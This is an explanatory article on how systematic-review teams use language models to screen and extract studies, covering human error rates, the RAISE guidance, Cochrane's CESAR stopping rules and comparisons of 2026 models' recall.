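# Human oversight of AI coders in systematic reviews: checking samples, measuring agreement and disclosing prompts and model versions

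## How studies are coded in a systematic review, and why two people do it

In a systematic review, researchers set a question in advance, look for every relevant study, judge each one against written criteria and combine the findings. The method took hold in medicine, and researchers in social policy and environmental science now use it too. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite an estimate of 28,959 such reviews in 2014, up from 1,024 in 1991.

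Much of the work in a systematic review is coding, which means recording judgements about individual studies, from "include" or "exclude" to the number of deaths in a trial's control group. By convention, two people code separately and then compare their results. Language models can now make many of the same judgements. How much checking the models need depends on what the two-person procedure protects against and how often people make mistakes.

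### From search to synthesis

A review team starts with a protocol that sets out the question and the eligibility criteria, which specify the participants, interventions, outcomes and study designs to include. Someone then searches bibliographic databases such as PubMed. The search is broad to avoid missing relevant studies, so it returns mostly irrelevant records, often thousands.

In title and abstract screening, reviewers read only the title and summary of each record, which takes roughly 0.9 minutes by the estimate Wang and colleagues use, and discard those that plainly fail the criteria. In full-text screening, they read the complete article for each remaining record, which takes about 7 minutes, and apply the criteria again now that they can see the study's methods. Wang and colleagues followed 139,467 records through 25 reviews at one American evidence centre. About 18% passed title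 and abstract screening, and 5.5% were included in the finished reviews.

Data extraction comes next and takes each reviewer about 53 minutes per study. Reviewers copy or derive facts and numbers from each included study into a fixed form, including who took part, what treatment they received, and how many in each group had the outcome. They also rate risk of bias, meaning how far flaws in a study's design or conduct could have distorted its result. Synthesis then combines the coded results, in prose or in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of the studies' results. An error at any earlier stage affects that average.

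### Codebooks, double coding and adjudication

A codebook lists the questions that coders must answer about each study, the allowed answers and the rules for choosing between them. Cochrane, the international network that publishes reviews of health interventions, advises in its handbook that closed questions with a set list of answers work better than open ones, provided the list includes "other". The list should also have separate options for "not reported" and "cannot tell", so that nobody has to guess later why an answer is missing. Questions should be about what the article reports, because a trial may have kept its participants unaware of their treatment without the article mentioning it. When an answer requires judgement, the coder copies out the passage it is based on.

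Teams test the codebook on a few studies before they rely on it. Nussbaumer-Streit, Sommer and colleagues, in *Rapid reviews methods series*, describe an error that such a pilot can catch, in which an extractor sometimes enters the number of people randomised and sometimes the number analysed. Both numbers are in the article, so nobody would spot the inconsistency by looking at one study.

In independent double coding, two people apply the same codebook to the same study without seeing each other's answers. According to Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review*, this lowers the risk of mistakes and keeps one person's biases from affecting which studies the review includes. The protection against bias is easy to overlook when the second coder is an AI.

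When the two coders disagree, the team resolves the case through adjudication, a procedure it chose beforehand. Usually the coders discuss the case, and a third person decides if they still disagree. At the abstract stage, many teams skip this step and keep any record that at least one coder votes to include, as in the reviews that Wang and colleagues studied. Agreement between coders is also evidence about the codebook, and reviewers report it with measures such as Cohen's kappa.

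Cochrane requires two people, working independently, to make the final decision on eligibility. Its standard on outcome data requires the same for extracting the numbers used in the synthesis. For the first pass through titles and abstracts, Cochrane considers two people desirable. JBI, which also sets review methods, asks for two people at both screening stages (*4.2.6 Selection of studies*).

### Recall, specificity, precision and prevalence

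Suppose a search returns 1,000 records and one person screens the abstracts. Fifty of the records are relevant according to the reference standard, which is the set of settled human decisions used to score a coder.

| | Truly relevant | Truly irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener includes | 43 | 200 | 243 |
| Screener excludes | 7 | 750 | 757 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all records that are relevant (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that the screener includes (43 of 50, or 86%). Specificity is the share of irrelevant records that the screener excludes (750 of 950, or 79%). Precision is the share of included records that are relevant (43 of 243, or 18%).

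Precision changes with prevalence even when the screener's skill does not. If 200 of the 1,000 records were relevant, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 51%. Accuracy is misleading here, because this screener gets 793 of 1,000 decisions right, while a screener who excluded every record unread would get 950 right and find none of the relevant ones.

### How often a single screener misses a study

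In a joint position statement on AI from Cochrane, JBI and two other review organisations, Flemyng (2025) gives a 13% risk that a single abstract screener wrongly excludes a relevant study. The figure comes from a randomised trial that Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues (2020) ran on Cochrane Crowd, an online platform where volunteers classify abstracts, and reported in *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*. A poster on the trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies*, reports that 491 people volunteered and 280 of them, from 60 countries, met the entry criteria. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 280 to 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. After a training exercise, the volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers scored these decisions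 against two published reviews.

Single screeners had a recall of 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6 to 91.2), so they missed 13% of the relevant studies. Pairs had a recall of 97.5% and missed about 3%. Specificity fell from 79.2% with one screener to 68.7% with two, as one would expect when one screener's vote is enough to keep a record.

The 13% is the average share of relevant studies that a lone screener misses, not the chance that a review misses any. If a question has ten relevant studies and a lone screener has an independent 13.4% chance of missing each one, the screener will miss at least one about three times in four.

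In the trial, two careful readers also misjudged the same records more often than chance would predict. If their errors were unrelated, a pair would correctly exclude only 63% of the irrelevant records (0.792 squared), but the pairs excluded 69%. Some abstracts are much more likely than others to mislead readers. A second coder, human or machine, therefore helps only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different records from the first.

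The trial's screeners were volunteers working outside any review team, on two topics. The trial also counted any study that the two published reviews had overlooked as irrelevant. Other estimates vary widely. The methodological review *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* drew on four evaluations with 23 single screenings. These missed a median of 5% of studies, with a range from 0 to 58%, according to the same research group's *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*. In three older benchmarks collected in *Text mining to support abstract screening for knowledge syntheses*, individual reviewers' recall ranged from 47% to 90%, and many of the reviewers were students.

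Instructions account for part of the spread. The Cochrane Crowd screened 10,198 records for the review *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety* and found 109 of the 123 eligible studies, a recall of 89%. The review attributes the shortfall to eligibility rules that were hard to apply and a training module with only five practice records. So 13% is a reasonable middle figure for one person working alone, though the figure varies.

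### What a missed study costs

At the trial's rates, one person screening the 1,000 records above misses about 7 of the 50 relevant studies and passes on about 200 irrelevant ones. Two people miss about 1 and pass on about 300. The second person therefore finds five or six more relevant studies but adds about 100 articles to read in full.

At 7 minutes each for two readers, those articles take about 23 hours, and the second pass through the abstracts takes another 15. Together these take about 38 hours, or roughly seven for each study that a single screener would have missed. Wang and colleagues quote an older estimate of 952 hours for a whole review that starts from 1,000 records, so the second screener adds about 4% to the total time.

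If a record is kept by mistake, two readers spend a total of 14 minutes on it before full-text screening removes it. But nobody looks again at discarded records, so a study excluded by mistake stays out of the review. The effect on the review's answer depends on which study is missing, so the team cannot tell whether the mistake changed its conclusions. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection* cites one analysis in which single screening substantially changed the conclusions in 3 of 6 screenings, and another that found no change.

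This is also why a single error rate for screening isn't very informative. Wang and colleagues report that 10.76% of individual abstract decisions in their 25 reviews disagreed with the final list of studies, ranging from about 6% to 21% across clinical areas. Most of these errors must have been mistaken votes to include, which the full-text stage corrects. About 12.6% of all records were rejected at that stage, and at least one of each record's two votes must have been a mistaken vote to include, which accounts for at least 6 of the 10.76 percentage points. The rate also leaves out every relevant study that both reviewers rejected, because those studies never reached the final list.

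### Errors in data extraction

Extraction errors are common too, and double coding has been less effective at preventing them. In *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked the data for 10,386 trials in 201 published reviews of side effects against the original sources. They could not reproduce the reviewers' numbers for 17.0% of the trials, and 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses contained at least one such trial.

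Some of the mistakes were serious. One review reported 482 cases of heart failure in a treatment group that had 68 cases. The extractor had copied the number of patients who stopped treatment because of toxicity. Another review swapped the sizes of the two groups. Xu and colleagues were able to recompute 288 meta-analyses with corrected data. The direction of the effect changed in 10 of them, and 19 gained or lost statistical significance.

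Of those 201 reviews, 167 reported that two people had extracted the data. The odds of error were not clearly lower in reviews that reported double extraction or a second check (odds ratio 0.9, confidence interval 0.3 to 2.5). So few reviews were left for comparison that this result can't show whether the practice reduces errors.

*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 100 participants extracted side-effect data from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments, then cross-checked the data. The order of the two sets was randomised. Before the check, 60 to 65% of the extracted studies contained an error, depending on the type of treatment, and 40 to 45% still did afterwards. Tang and colleagues suggest that reviewers consider a third extraction.

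*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) found a much lower error rate of 11.0% for human-only extraction in six working reviews, with major errors in 2.7% of items. Much of the gap could arise because Gartlehner and colleagues counted single data items, while Tang and colleagues counted whole studies. If a study has eight items and each independently has an 11% chance of being wrong, 61% of studies will contain at least one error.

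In the literature reviewed in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), novices and experienced extractors alike made errors in about a quarter of extractions, so experience seems to help less than one would hope. Mathes and colleagues found only one study that compared two independent extractors with one extractor whose work a second person verified. Independent extraction produced significantly fewer errors, but it took 49 minutes longer on average and the pooled results hardly differed.

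### What a language model adds

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use those predictions to answer questions. The prompt is everything the user sends to the model for a given answer. In screening, it typically consists of the eligibility criteria, one record's title and abstract, and a request for "include" or "exclude". The prompt serves the same purpose as a codebook, and vague criteria cause the same problems in both.

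Older screening tools such as Abstrackr and RobotAnalyst learn from the reviewers' decisions, then rank the remaining abstracts so that likely inclusions come first. People still make the decisions, though they may stop reading before the end of the list. An AI coder needs no such training examples. It works from written instructions and returns a judgement on each record, or a number from each article, so it can itself make any of the errors in the two-by-two table.

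The model version is the exact identifier of the model that produced an answer. Developers replace models often, sometimes without changing the product name, and a new version may code the same record differently. Gartlehner and colleagues used three versions of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet) during their extraction study, which is like a human team replacing its second coder twice during a review.

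## What current guidance requires, and where it gives no number

In November 2025, the main review organisations adopted a joint position statement on AI, which now applies to teams that publish with them. These organisations are Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration (which publishes reviews on social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Flemyng and twelve co-authors wrote the statement, and each organisation published it in its own journal. It covers what a team has to justify, test and report, but sets no minimum accuracy for an AI coder.

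### The joint position statement

Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, an article of June 2026 for Cochrane authors, boils the statement down to four expectations:

1. The review's authors answer for the whole review, including the decision to use AI.
2. They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
3. They report the use fully.
4. They use AI with human oversight.

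Review authors must report using AI whenever it makes or suggests a judgement, which includes every kind of coding, from eligibility to risk of bias. They generally don't have to declare AI used only to correct spelling.

The difficult part is showing that AI does not harm the review. Flemyng and her co-authors treat this as a trade-off that the team settles while writing the protocol, along with those about time, staff and scope. The team considers who will use the review, how much error its conclusions can tolerate and how to limit the damage from errors. Their example is the rapid review, where one person often screens abstracts alone. Adding AI as a second reader carries little risk there, because it could catch some of the studies that this person misses. Replacing one of two human screeners with an AI coder needs more justification, because it removes a safeguard.

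The co-authors let a team justify using a tool by citing published evaluations of it, or another review of similar scope that used the tool and justified doing so. If the team is still unsure, it may need to pilot the tool on its own material, though the co-authors admit that the pilot may take more effort than the tool saves.

The expectation of human oversight is looser than the term, which suggests a person watching the AI's decisions. In the June article, Flemyng tells teams that if they meet the other three expectations, they have met this one too, because oversight comes down to a conscious and accountable decision to use the tool. That definition doesn't require anyone to reread a given share of the AI's answers. Teams have to turn to RAISE for that.

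### RAISE and the responsible handover

RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) is the longer guidance that the four organisations support. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, reports that the work began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, and that the group posted a first version in September 2024. RAISE now consists of three papers: recommendations for each role, from reviewers to software developers; advice on building and evaluating tools; and advice on choosing and using them. Cochrane's annual methods report (2026) dates the current version, the fourth, to early March 2026.

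The third paper contains the "responsible handover framework", a set of questions for a team to answer before it hands a task to a tool. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, turn its five areas into a checklist:

- Purpose: whether the tool's intended use matches the team's task, whether the planned human oversight is appropriate and, for a language model, whether there is a record of the model version and prompts.
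- Data: where the training and test data came from, whether they resemble the review's subject, and whether the developers kept the two apart.
- Performance: whether anyone has validated the tool in enough detail for others to repeat the work, whether it meets the team's own threshold, and whether its performance could change over time.
- Usability: whether the team has the skills, money and support to use the tool reliably.
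- Transparency and licensing: whether the terms of use are acceptable, and whether the company will train its models on the articles that the team uploads.

The question about data is hardest to answer when the tool is a language model. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare a student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper with one who scored 68% honestly. Developers rarely disclose a model's training data, which may well include published reviews, so a high score on a published review's records could partly reflect memorization. A team that tests the model on its own unfinished review mostly avoids this problem, because the answers have not been published.

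After completing the checklist, the team decides whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or stop. Flemyng lists reasons to stop, including performance claims that come only from the developer, no published validation in a relevant context, and no way to monitor or audit what the tool does. A team can also drop a tool just because it slows the work.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a team that keeps a review of climate-related health measures continuously up to date for national policymakers, under heavy time pressure. The team wants AI to screen titles and abstracts. If the tool performs acceptably, it makes the decisions, flags disagreements and leaves every decision open to audit. Otherwise it only makes suggestions and people decide. How much work people do therefore depends on what counts as acceptable performance, which the team decides under the framework.

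### Five grades of permitted use

RAISE also grades what teams may do with AI at each stage of a review. Cochrane reproduces the definitions. The examples below come from Cochrane's excerpt, from Thomas and Hair, and from *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* by Nested Knowledge, which sells review software and describes its summary as its own interpretation of RAISE.

| Grade | What the team may do | Example |
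|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for use | Use the output directly, while allowing for its limitations | Software that counts keywords to suggest search terms |
| Human verification required | Use the output after a person has checked it, typically all of it | A language model's draft of a protocol |
| Requires validation within the review | Use the output if a test inside this review shows adequate performance | Screening, data extraction and quality assessment |
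| Exploratory and supplementary | Use the output as a starting point or an extra, never as a replacement | An AI search for studies that the database search missed |
| Not acceptable | Do not rely on the output | A language model combining results across studies |

For coding, the current recommendation on language models is "proceed with mitigations". Flemyng writes that this applies to every tool built on a language model, because nobody understands their inner workings well, but the grades vary a little by task. Cochrane's excerpt rates AI search agents acceptable for getting an early sense of the literature but not for the formal search, and Nested Knowledge reports that RAISE rules out language models for quantitative synthesis. There are two kinds of mitigation for coding.

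### Verification and validation

Verification means that people check the AI's actual outputs and correct them. For example, if a team asks a language model to translate its PubMed search into another database's syntax, an information specialist reads the translated search line by line and fixes any mistakes before running it. The team doesn't need to know how often the model gets such translations wrong, because a person has checked this one.

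Validation within the review means testing the AI coder on some of the review's own records to decide whether to rely on it for the rest. For example, if a search returns 6,000 abstracts, two people screen a random sample in the usual way, the AI coder screens the same abstracts, and the team compares the results. If the AI coder does well enough, the team uses its decisions on the remaining abstracts without reading them. Some of those decisions will be wrong, which the team accepts because it has estimated how many.

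Verification removes individual errors but requires a person to check every item, while validation estimates how many errors there are without removing them. The tradeoff depends on the task. Checking an AI's decision on an abstract requires reading the abstract, which is most of the work of screening it, whereas checking an extracted number may only require finding it in the article.

The sources differ on whether a team may choose between checking every AI output and validating the AI. Thomas and Hair list all AI use in screening, extraction and quality assessment under validation. Flemyng tells teams using language models to do either one, and Nested Knowledge reads RAISE the same way, as requiring teams to check 100% of the outputs or show that they are adequate. The either-or reading makes more sense, because if people have checked every extracted number against its article, a separate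 estimate of the AI's error rate adds little to the finished review.

For either kind of mitigation, the 2026 guidance requires more than the position statement did. A team can no longer justify using a language model solely by citing someone else's evaluation.

### What counts as good enough

A team that chooses validation needs to know what result counts as a pass. RAISE calls for adequate performance and gives "comparable to human performance" as an example. This leaves the threshold unclear, because recall in the Cochrane Crowd trial was 87% for single volunteers and 97.5% for pairs, and a team could describe a tool that matched either figure as comparable to humans.

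Flemyng acknowledges that there is no agreement on how well a tool must perform to be "good enough", or on how confident a team must be that it reaches that level. Thomas and Hair told a US standards committee the same in April 2026. In *Study protocol for evaluating automation of systematic review processes*, Virendrakumar, Waddington and colleagues (2026) plan to update a map of cataract research and describe the best accuracy threshold for their screening software as unclear.

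The closest thing to a public view is a survey reported in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025). It was open to anyone interested in evidence synthesis and AI from 3 June to 2 July 2025, and 92 people responded. The questions covered whether expectations changed with the type of review and with how confident respondents wanted to be in the result. For screening with AI, expected recall ranged from 85% to 92.5%. Expectations were 95% for data extraction and 90% for risk of bias.

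Respondents expected an AI coder to do about as well as a single human screener or somewhat better, but not as well as a pair. They wanted higher accuracy in systematic reviews than in other types of review, at least for searching and screening. They also supported AI as long as its errors didn't affect the review's findings or conclusions. An average error rate isn't enough to tell whether a tool meets that condition.

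These data are weak support for a rule. There were only 92 respondents, and they were self-selected. Flemyng also notes that some were confused about what precision and recall meant in the questions, and about the difference between high and low confidence.

### CESAR's stopping rules

Cochrane has nevertheless turned those answers into numbers for a study called CESAR. Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues published the protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods*, in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2026. They borrowed the design from adaptive platform trials in medicine, in which several treatments share one control group and researchers drop weak treatments and add new ones without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are AI tools and the control is two people working independently.

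Gartlehner's April 2026 presentation, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describes a study within 10 to 15 updates of existing Cochrane reviews, covering abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers assign tools by block randomisation and compare the human-only process with a semi-automated and a fully automated one. They record accuracy, time and usability, and they repeat the fully automated tasks ten times within a day to see whether recall stays the same. They also classify extraction errors by consequence, and count an error as major if it could lead to erroneous conclusions when left uncorrected.

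Developers submitted 48 tools. Cochrane scored them, and its AI Methods Group ranked a shortlist of nine. Laser AI and Nested Knowledge came top, with five more tools in reserve. Cochrane weighed alignment with RAISE alongside data protection, usability and fit with its own software. Laser AI scored 6 out of 10 for alignment with RAISE, behind Nested Knowledge with 8 and four other tools with 7. Cochrane stresses that selection is not an endorsement. Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of his employers, holds equity in Nested Knowledge and that he has no personal stake.

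The researchers will drop a tool at an interim analysis if it crosses either of two lines.

| Measure | Boundary for the estimate itself | Margin for the 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, screening | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity, full-text screening only | 50% | 60% |
| Recall, data extraction | 90% (April) or 92% (June) | 98% (April) or 97% (June) |
| Major errors, data extraction | 3% | 2.5% (April) or 2% (June) |
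| Usability score, out of 100 | 57 | 75 |

The April figures are Gartlehner's, and the June figures are from Flemyng's article. The two sets agree on screening but differ on extraction, so a team that wants to use the extraction figures should take them from the journal version of the protocol.

Under the recall rule, a tool that finds 45 of 50 relevant records stays in the study. Its recall is 90%, which is above the 80% threshold, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 96%, so the upper limit is above 95%. A tool that finds 450 of 500 also has 90% recall, but it is excluded because its interval is narrower, at about 87% to 92%, and the upper limit is below 95%.

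A tool that CESAR's criteria don't rule out may still fall short of 95% recall, and a tool is less likely to be ruled out when there are few relevant records to test it on. Quoting 95% as a pass mark or 80% as an acceptable recall is a misreading of CESAR. Single volunteers in the Cochrane Crowd trial achieved recall above 80%.

The threshold for major errors also needs care because the rule and its explanation imply different confidence limits. Both presentations compare the upper limit of the confidence interval with the margin, but for an error rate the upper limit is the pessimistic end. A tool that made no major errors in 100 extracted items would have an upper limit of about 3.6% and would fail. Gartlehner explains the margin as a test of whether "even the most optimistic estimate" falls short, which for errors would mean the lower limit. A team that copies the rule should decide which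 limit to use.

Abstract screening has a threshold for recall but none for specificity. A tool that kept every abstract would have perfect recall and so meet the threshold, though it would be useless. The study's data on time spent and the proportion of records included would reveal such a tool.

Most of these numbers come from opinion. Gartlehner set the recall boundaries at the 25th and 75th percentiles of what survey respondents expected, so three-quarters of respondents wanted recall above the lower boundary and a quarter wanted it above the higher one. His figures for major errors have a firmer basis, because they come from the extraction study, in which human-only extraction produced major errors in 2.7% of items.

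Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026 and results for the second half of the year. In September 2026 it still expected findings "later in the year". These will be useful but won't settle the question for everyone, because the reviews are a convenience sample, the statistics are exploratory and descriptive, and all the reviews are updates whose eligibility criteria an earlier team has already tried out.

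### Health agencies and the US National Academies

Health technology agencies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, and they rely heavily on systematic reviews. The British agency NICE has a position statement on AI in the evidence it evaluates. A library guide from King's College London quotes the statement's aims, which are to set out what NICE expects, point to existing regulations and good practice, and help NICE committees critique the use of AI. The quoted aims do not include a required level of accuracy.

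Two other agencies have been involved through individual staff. Lenkewitz, who wrote the handover checklist with Flemyng, is an information specialist at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. She and Flemyng are both RAISE authors. Chris Kamel of Canada's Drug Agency co-wrote *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues, 2025), the position statement of Cochrane's group on rapid reviews. Neither the checklist nor the position statement is agency policy, so a company preparing a submission should ask the agency directly.

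In the United States, a National Academies committee is updating the standards in *Finding What Works in Health Care* and was still taking evidence in April 2026. At a session of the National Academies webinar series *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), Thomas and Hair asked the committee to build the four expectations into the new standards, with the handover framework as the way to meet the first. They didn't ask for a minimum recall. Four days later the committee heard from Gartlehner and the developers of both CESAR tools.

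### Should there be a fixed number?

One reason to require a number is honesty, because a team that decides what is good enough after seeing how its AI coder performed can justify almost any result. Flemyng argues that thresholds make decisions consistent and prevent methods from degrading, and she advises teams to set theirs in advance. A common threshold would also prevent a team from choosing a low one to suit its tool. Editors could apply it without being experts in machine learning, and developers would know what to aim for.

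*Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they often stopped using the tools. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a given tool worked.

The first argument against setting one figure for all reviews is that some errors matter more than others. Two tools with 95% recall can miss different studies, and only one may miss a study that matters to the conclusions. A quick overview for an internal meeting can also tolerate more misses than a review behind a national guideline. The position statement asks teams to weigh these differences, and a single figure would take that decision away from them.

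A percentage alone is also incomplete. In the example above, the test contained only 50 relevant records, so a recall of 90% was compatible with a true value anywhere from 79% to 96%. Under a rule of "at least 90%", some tools would pass or fail by chance unless the rule also specified how certain the team must be. Meeting that requirement would take many more relevant records than most reviews contain.

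The score also depends on the reference standard. If two people wrongly exclude a study and the AI coder keeps it, the AI's correct decision is scored as an error. As AI coders improve, more of their apparent errors will be correct decisions like this, and tools could start to fail a high fixed threshold because they disagree with human mistakes. Teams can reduce the problem by having a person recheck each disagreement.

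The strongest objection to a universal minimum currently seems to be that nobody has good grounds for any particular figure. A minimum adopted today would probably rest on the same 92 survey responses as CESAR's. Those responses are a reasonable basis for a study that can revise its rules as it goes, and CESAR's extraction figures did change between two presentations a couple of months apart. The responses are not strong enough evidence for an editor to reject reviews that fall below the minimum.

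A team still has to choose a number of its own, because otherwise it has nothing to compare the result of its validation within the review with. The protocol can state the lowest recall the team will accept, how certain the team must be that the AI coder reaches it, and why that is tolerable for the people who will use the review. Readers can then object to the number itself, for example if they think 90% is too low for a drug safety question.

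## Screening: which AI decisions people must check

A team that uses AI to screen titles and abstracts mainly has to decide who checks the records the AI discards, because nobody looks at discarded records again. Suppose a search returns 5,000 records and 250 are relevant, the same 5% as in the earlier example. At 0.9 minutes per abstract, two people who each screen every record without AI need 150 hours in total.

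| Arrangement | Records one person reads | Hours | A relevant study is lost if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an AI both code everything | 5,000 | 75 | both exclude it |
| The AI ranks the records and the person stops at a statistical rule | about 3,000 | 45 | it is in the unread part, or the person excludes it |
| The AI excludes, and the person reads what it keeps plus 500 discards | about 1,400 | 21 | the AI excludes it and the sample misses it, or the person excludes it |
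| Two models decide and the person settles disagreements | about 400 to 1,900 | 6 to 29 | both models exclude it, or the person does |

The hours double if two people read the same records.

### How well 2026 models screen

Two tests from autumn 2026 gave very different results. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on three topics in materials science. Experts labelled 200 to 440 records per topic, and the models applied the same written criteria. All five proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) between 0.93 and 0.98 on every topic. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol would screen 10,000 records in about four minutes for $41.

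Balanced accuracy can hide a modest recall. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol imply that it found roughly 94% of the relevant records on one topic, 98% on another and 88% on the third, lithium extraction. The lithium figure is uncertain because the model found only 15 relevant records among all 2,533, which means the test can't have contained many more than 17.

Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested models using the records and criteria of 24 published reviews. On a sample of 1,726 records, eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 59% of the relevant records on average, while seven older models missed 49%. The newer models were stricter, and 64% of the records they included were relevant, compared with 58% for the older models. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score of the 15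 models but found only 38% of the relevant records.

Both groups ran most models at a low reasoning setting, so the setting doesn't explain the gap. The criteria probably explain part of it. Li and colleagues' experts applied the same criteria that the models received, whereas Huotala and colleagues took theirs from finished reviews, where some rules concern things an abstract rarely mentions, such as the publication venue. But rewriting the criteria for seven difficult reviews, by spelling out abbreviations and dropping rules that can't be checked from an abstract, improved the models' performance only slightly. Some of the labels are also odd. In two of the 24 reviews every record counts as included, so those lists can't be the raw results of a search.

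A third test falls between these two. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports a preregistered comparison from a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. The review lead screened 1,131 records, four trained students split the same records among themselves, and the researchers ran ChatGPT and Gemini models on the records seven times. The lead, the students and GPT-5.4 each found 82 to 83% of the studies that proved eligible.

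GPT-5.4 did that well only when it received the records in files of about 100. When the researchers uploaded all 1,131 at once, it found 67%. *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* (2026), however, reports that large batches reduce accuracy only slightly, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate across the widest range of sizes. A team should therefore test the exact set-up it plans to use, including the number of records per request.

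### A person and an AI both read everything

In this arrangement the AI replaces the second human screener, which saves 75 of the 150 hours. The person and the AI each code all 5,000 records, and any record that either of them keeps goes on to full-text screening. The person has to decide before seeing the AI's answer so that the two readings stay independent.

Figalová and colleagues paired their results in this way. The last column of the table shows how many eligible records both members of a pair would have missed if their errors were unrelated, calculated from the product of their separate miss rates.

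| Pair | Eligible records found, of 316 | Records kept, of 1,131 | Missed by both | Expected if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review lead and students | 310 (98.1%) | 647 | 6 | 10 |
| Review lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 (97.2%) | 648 | 9 | 9 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 296 (93.7%) | 648 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 (93.4%) | 820 | 21 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 run twice | 276 (87.3%) | 548 | 40 | 9 |

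When the lead was the human reader, replacing the second human with GPT-5.4 meant missing three additional eligible records and added almost no full-text reading. With the students, it meant missing 14 additional eligible records. At these rates, the 5,000-record review would miss about 5 of its 250 relevant studies with two people, 7 with the lead and GPT-5.4, and 16 with the students and GPT-5.4.

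These figures overstate every pair's performance. The researchers checked eligibility only for records that at least one of four screening runs had kept, so an eligible study that all four discarded doesn't count as missed. A later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 records that the four had discarded, and two of them needed a full-text check but never got one. The lead also made the final eligibility decisions, which may favour the pairs that include the lead.

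A team with more time can keep two human screeners and add the AI as a third. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) tried GPT-5 in this role for full-text screening in three orthopaedic reviews. This saves no labour, but it gives each study another chance of being kept.

### The AI ranks the records and people stop early

Ranking tools such as Abstrackr, which put the records most likely to be relevant first, save no reading unless people stop screening before the end of the list. People have to choose when to stop without knowing how many relevant records are left.

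Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated ranked screening on 81 sets of real screening decisions, averaging 3,600 records each, and tested 15 ways of deciding when to stop. The ranking worked well. In half of the simulations, people would have found 99% of the relevant records by reading 49% of the total or less, though in a quarter they would have had to read at least 66%. For a set of 5,000 records, 49% is about 2,450, but people could stop exactly there only if they already knew which records were relevant.

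A common rule of thumb is to stop screening after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. Repke and colleagues found that relevant records often stop appearing for a while and then resume, and most rules end screening during the gap. Only one of the 15 methods they tested, a statistical test called CMH, reliably met its recall target. Another method, QUANT_CI, was usually safe, but it sometimes stopped too early and in about half of the simulations never stopped.

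CMH tests the assumption that people have missed the recall target, and they can stop once it becomes implausible. The test treats the latest stretch of records as if people had drawn it at random from all the records unread when the stretch began. Suppose they have found 240 relevant records, 2,500 are unread, and the target is 95% recall. Recall is below 95% only if at least 13 relevant records remain. If 13 remained, the chance that a random draw of about 510 records included none of them would be less than 5%. So after about 510 irrelevant records in a row, people can stop with 95% confidence, having read about 3,000 records in total. The test is cautious because a good ranking would have brought any remaining relevant records forward sooner than a random draw.

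The saving shrinks when relevant records are rare. If the same search contained only 50 relevant records and people had found 48, three remaining records would be enough to put recall below 95%. People would need to see about 1,580 irrelevant records in a row before stopping, and would read about 4,080 of the 5,000.

The test also counts only the relevant records the readers recognised. If a lone reader misses 13% of the relevant records they read, as volunteers did in the Cochrane Crowd trial, the test can't detect it. A team that stops early with one reader therefore loses both the relevant studies left unread and those the reader misses.

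Software is another obstacle. Repke and colleagues list Covidence, EPPI-Reviewer, Abstrackr, Rayyan and NACSOS as tools that rank records, but only NACSOS has a built-in statistical stopping rule, and some popular platforms don't show the figures needed to calculate one elsewhere. Their simulations didn't use large language models for ranking. DESTinY, a research project on AI in evidence synthesis, lists as an open question whether ranking with a stopping rule is the best way to screen with such models.

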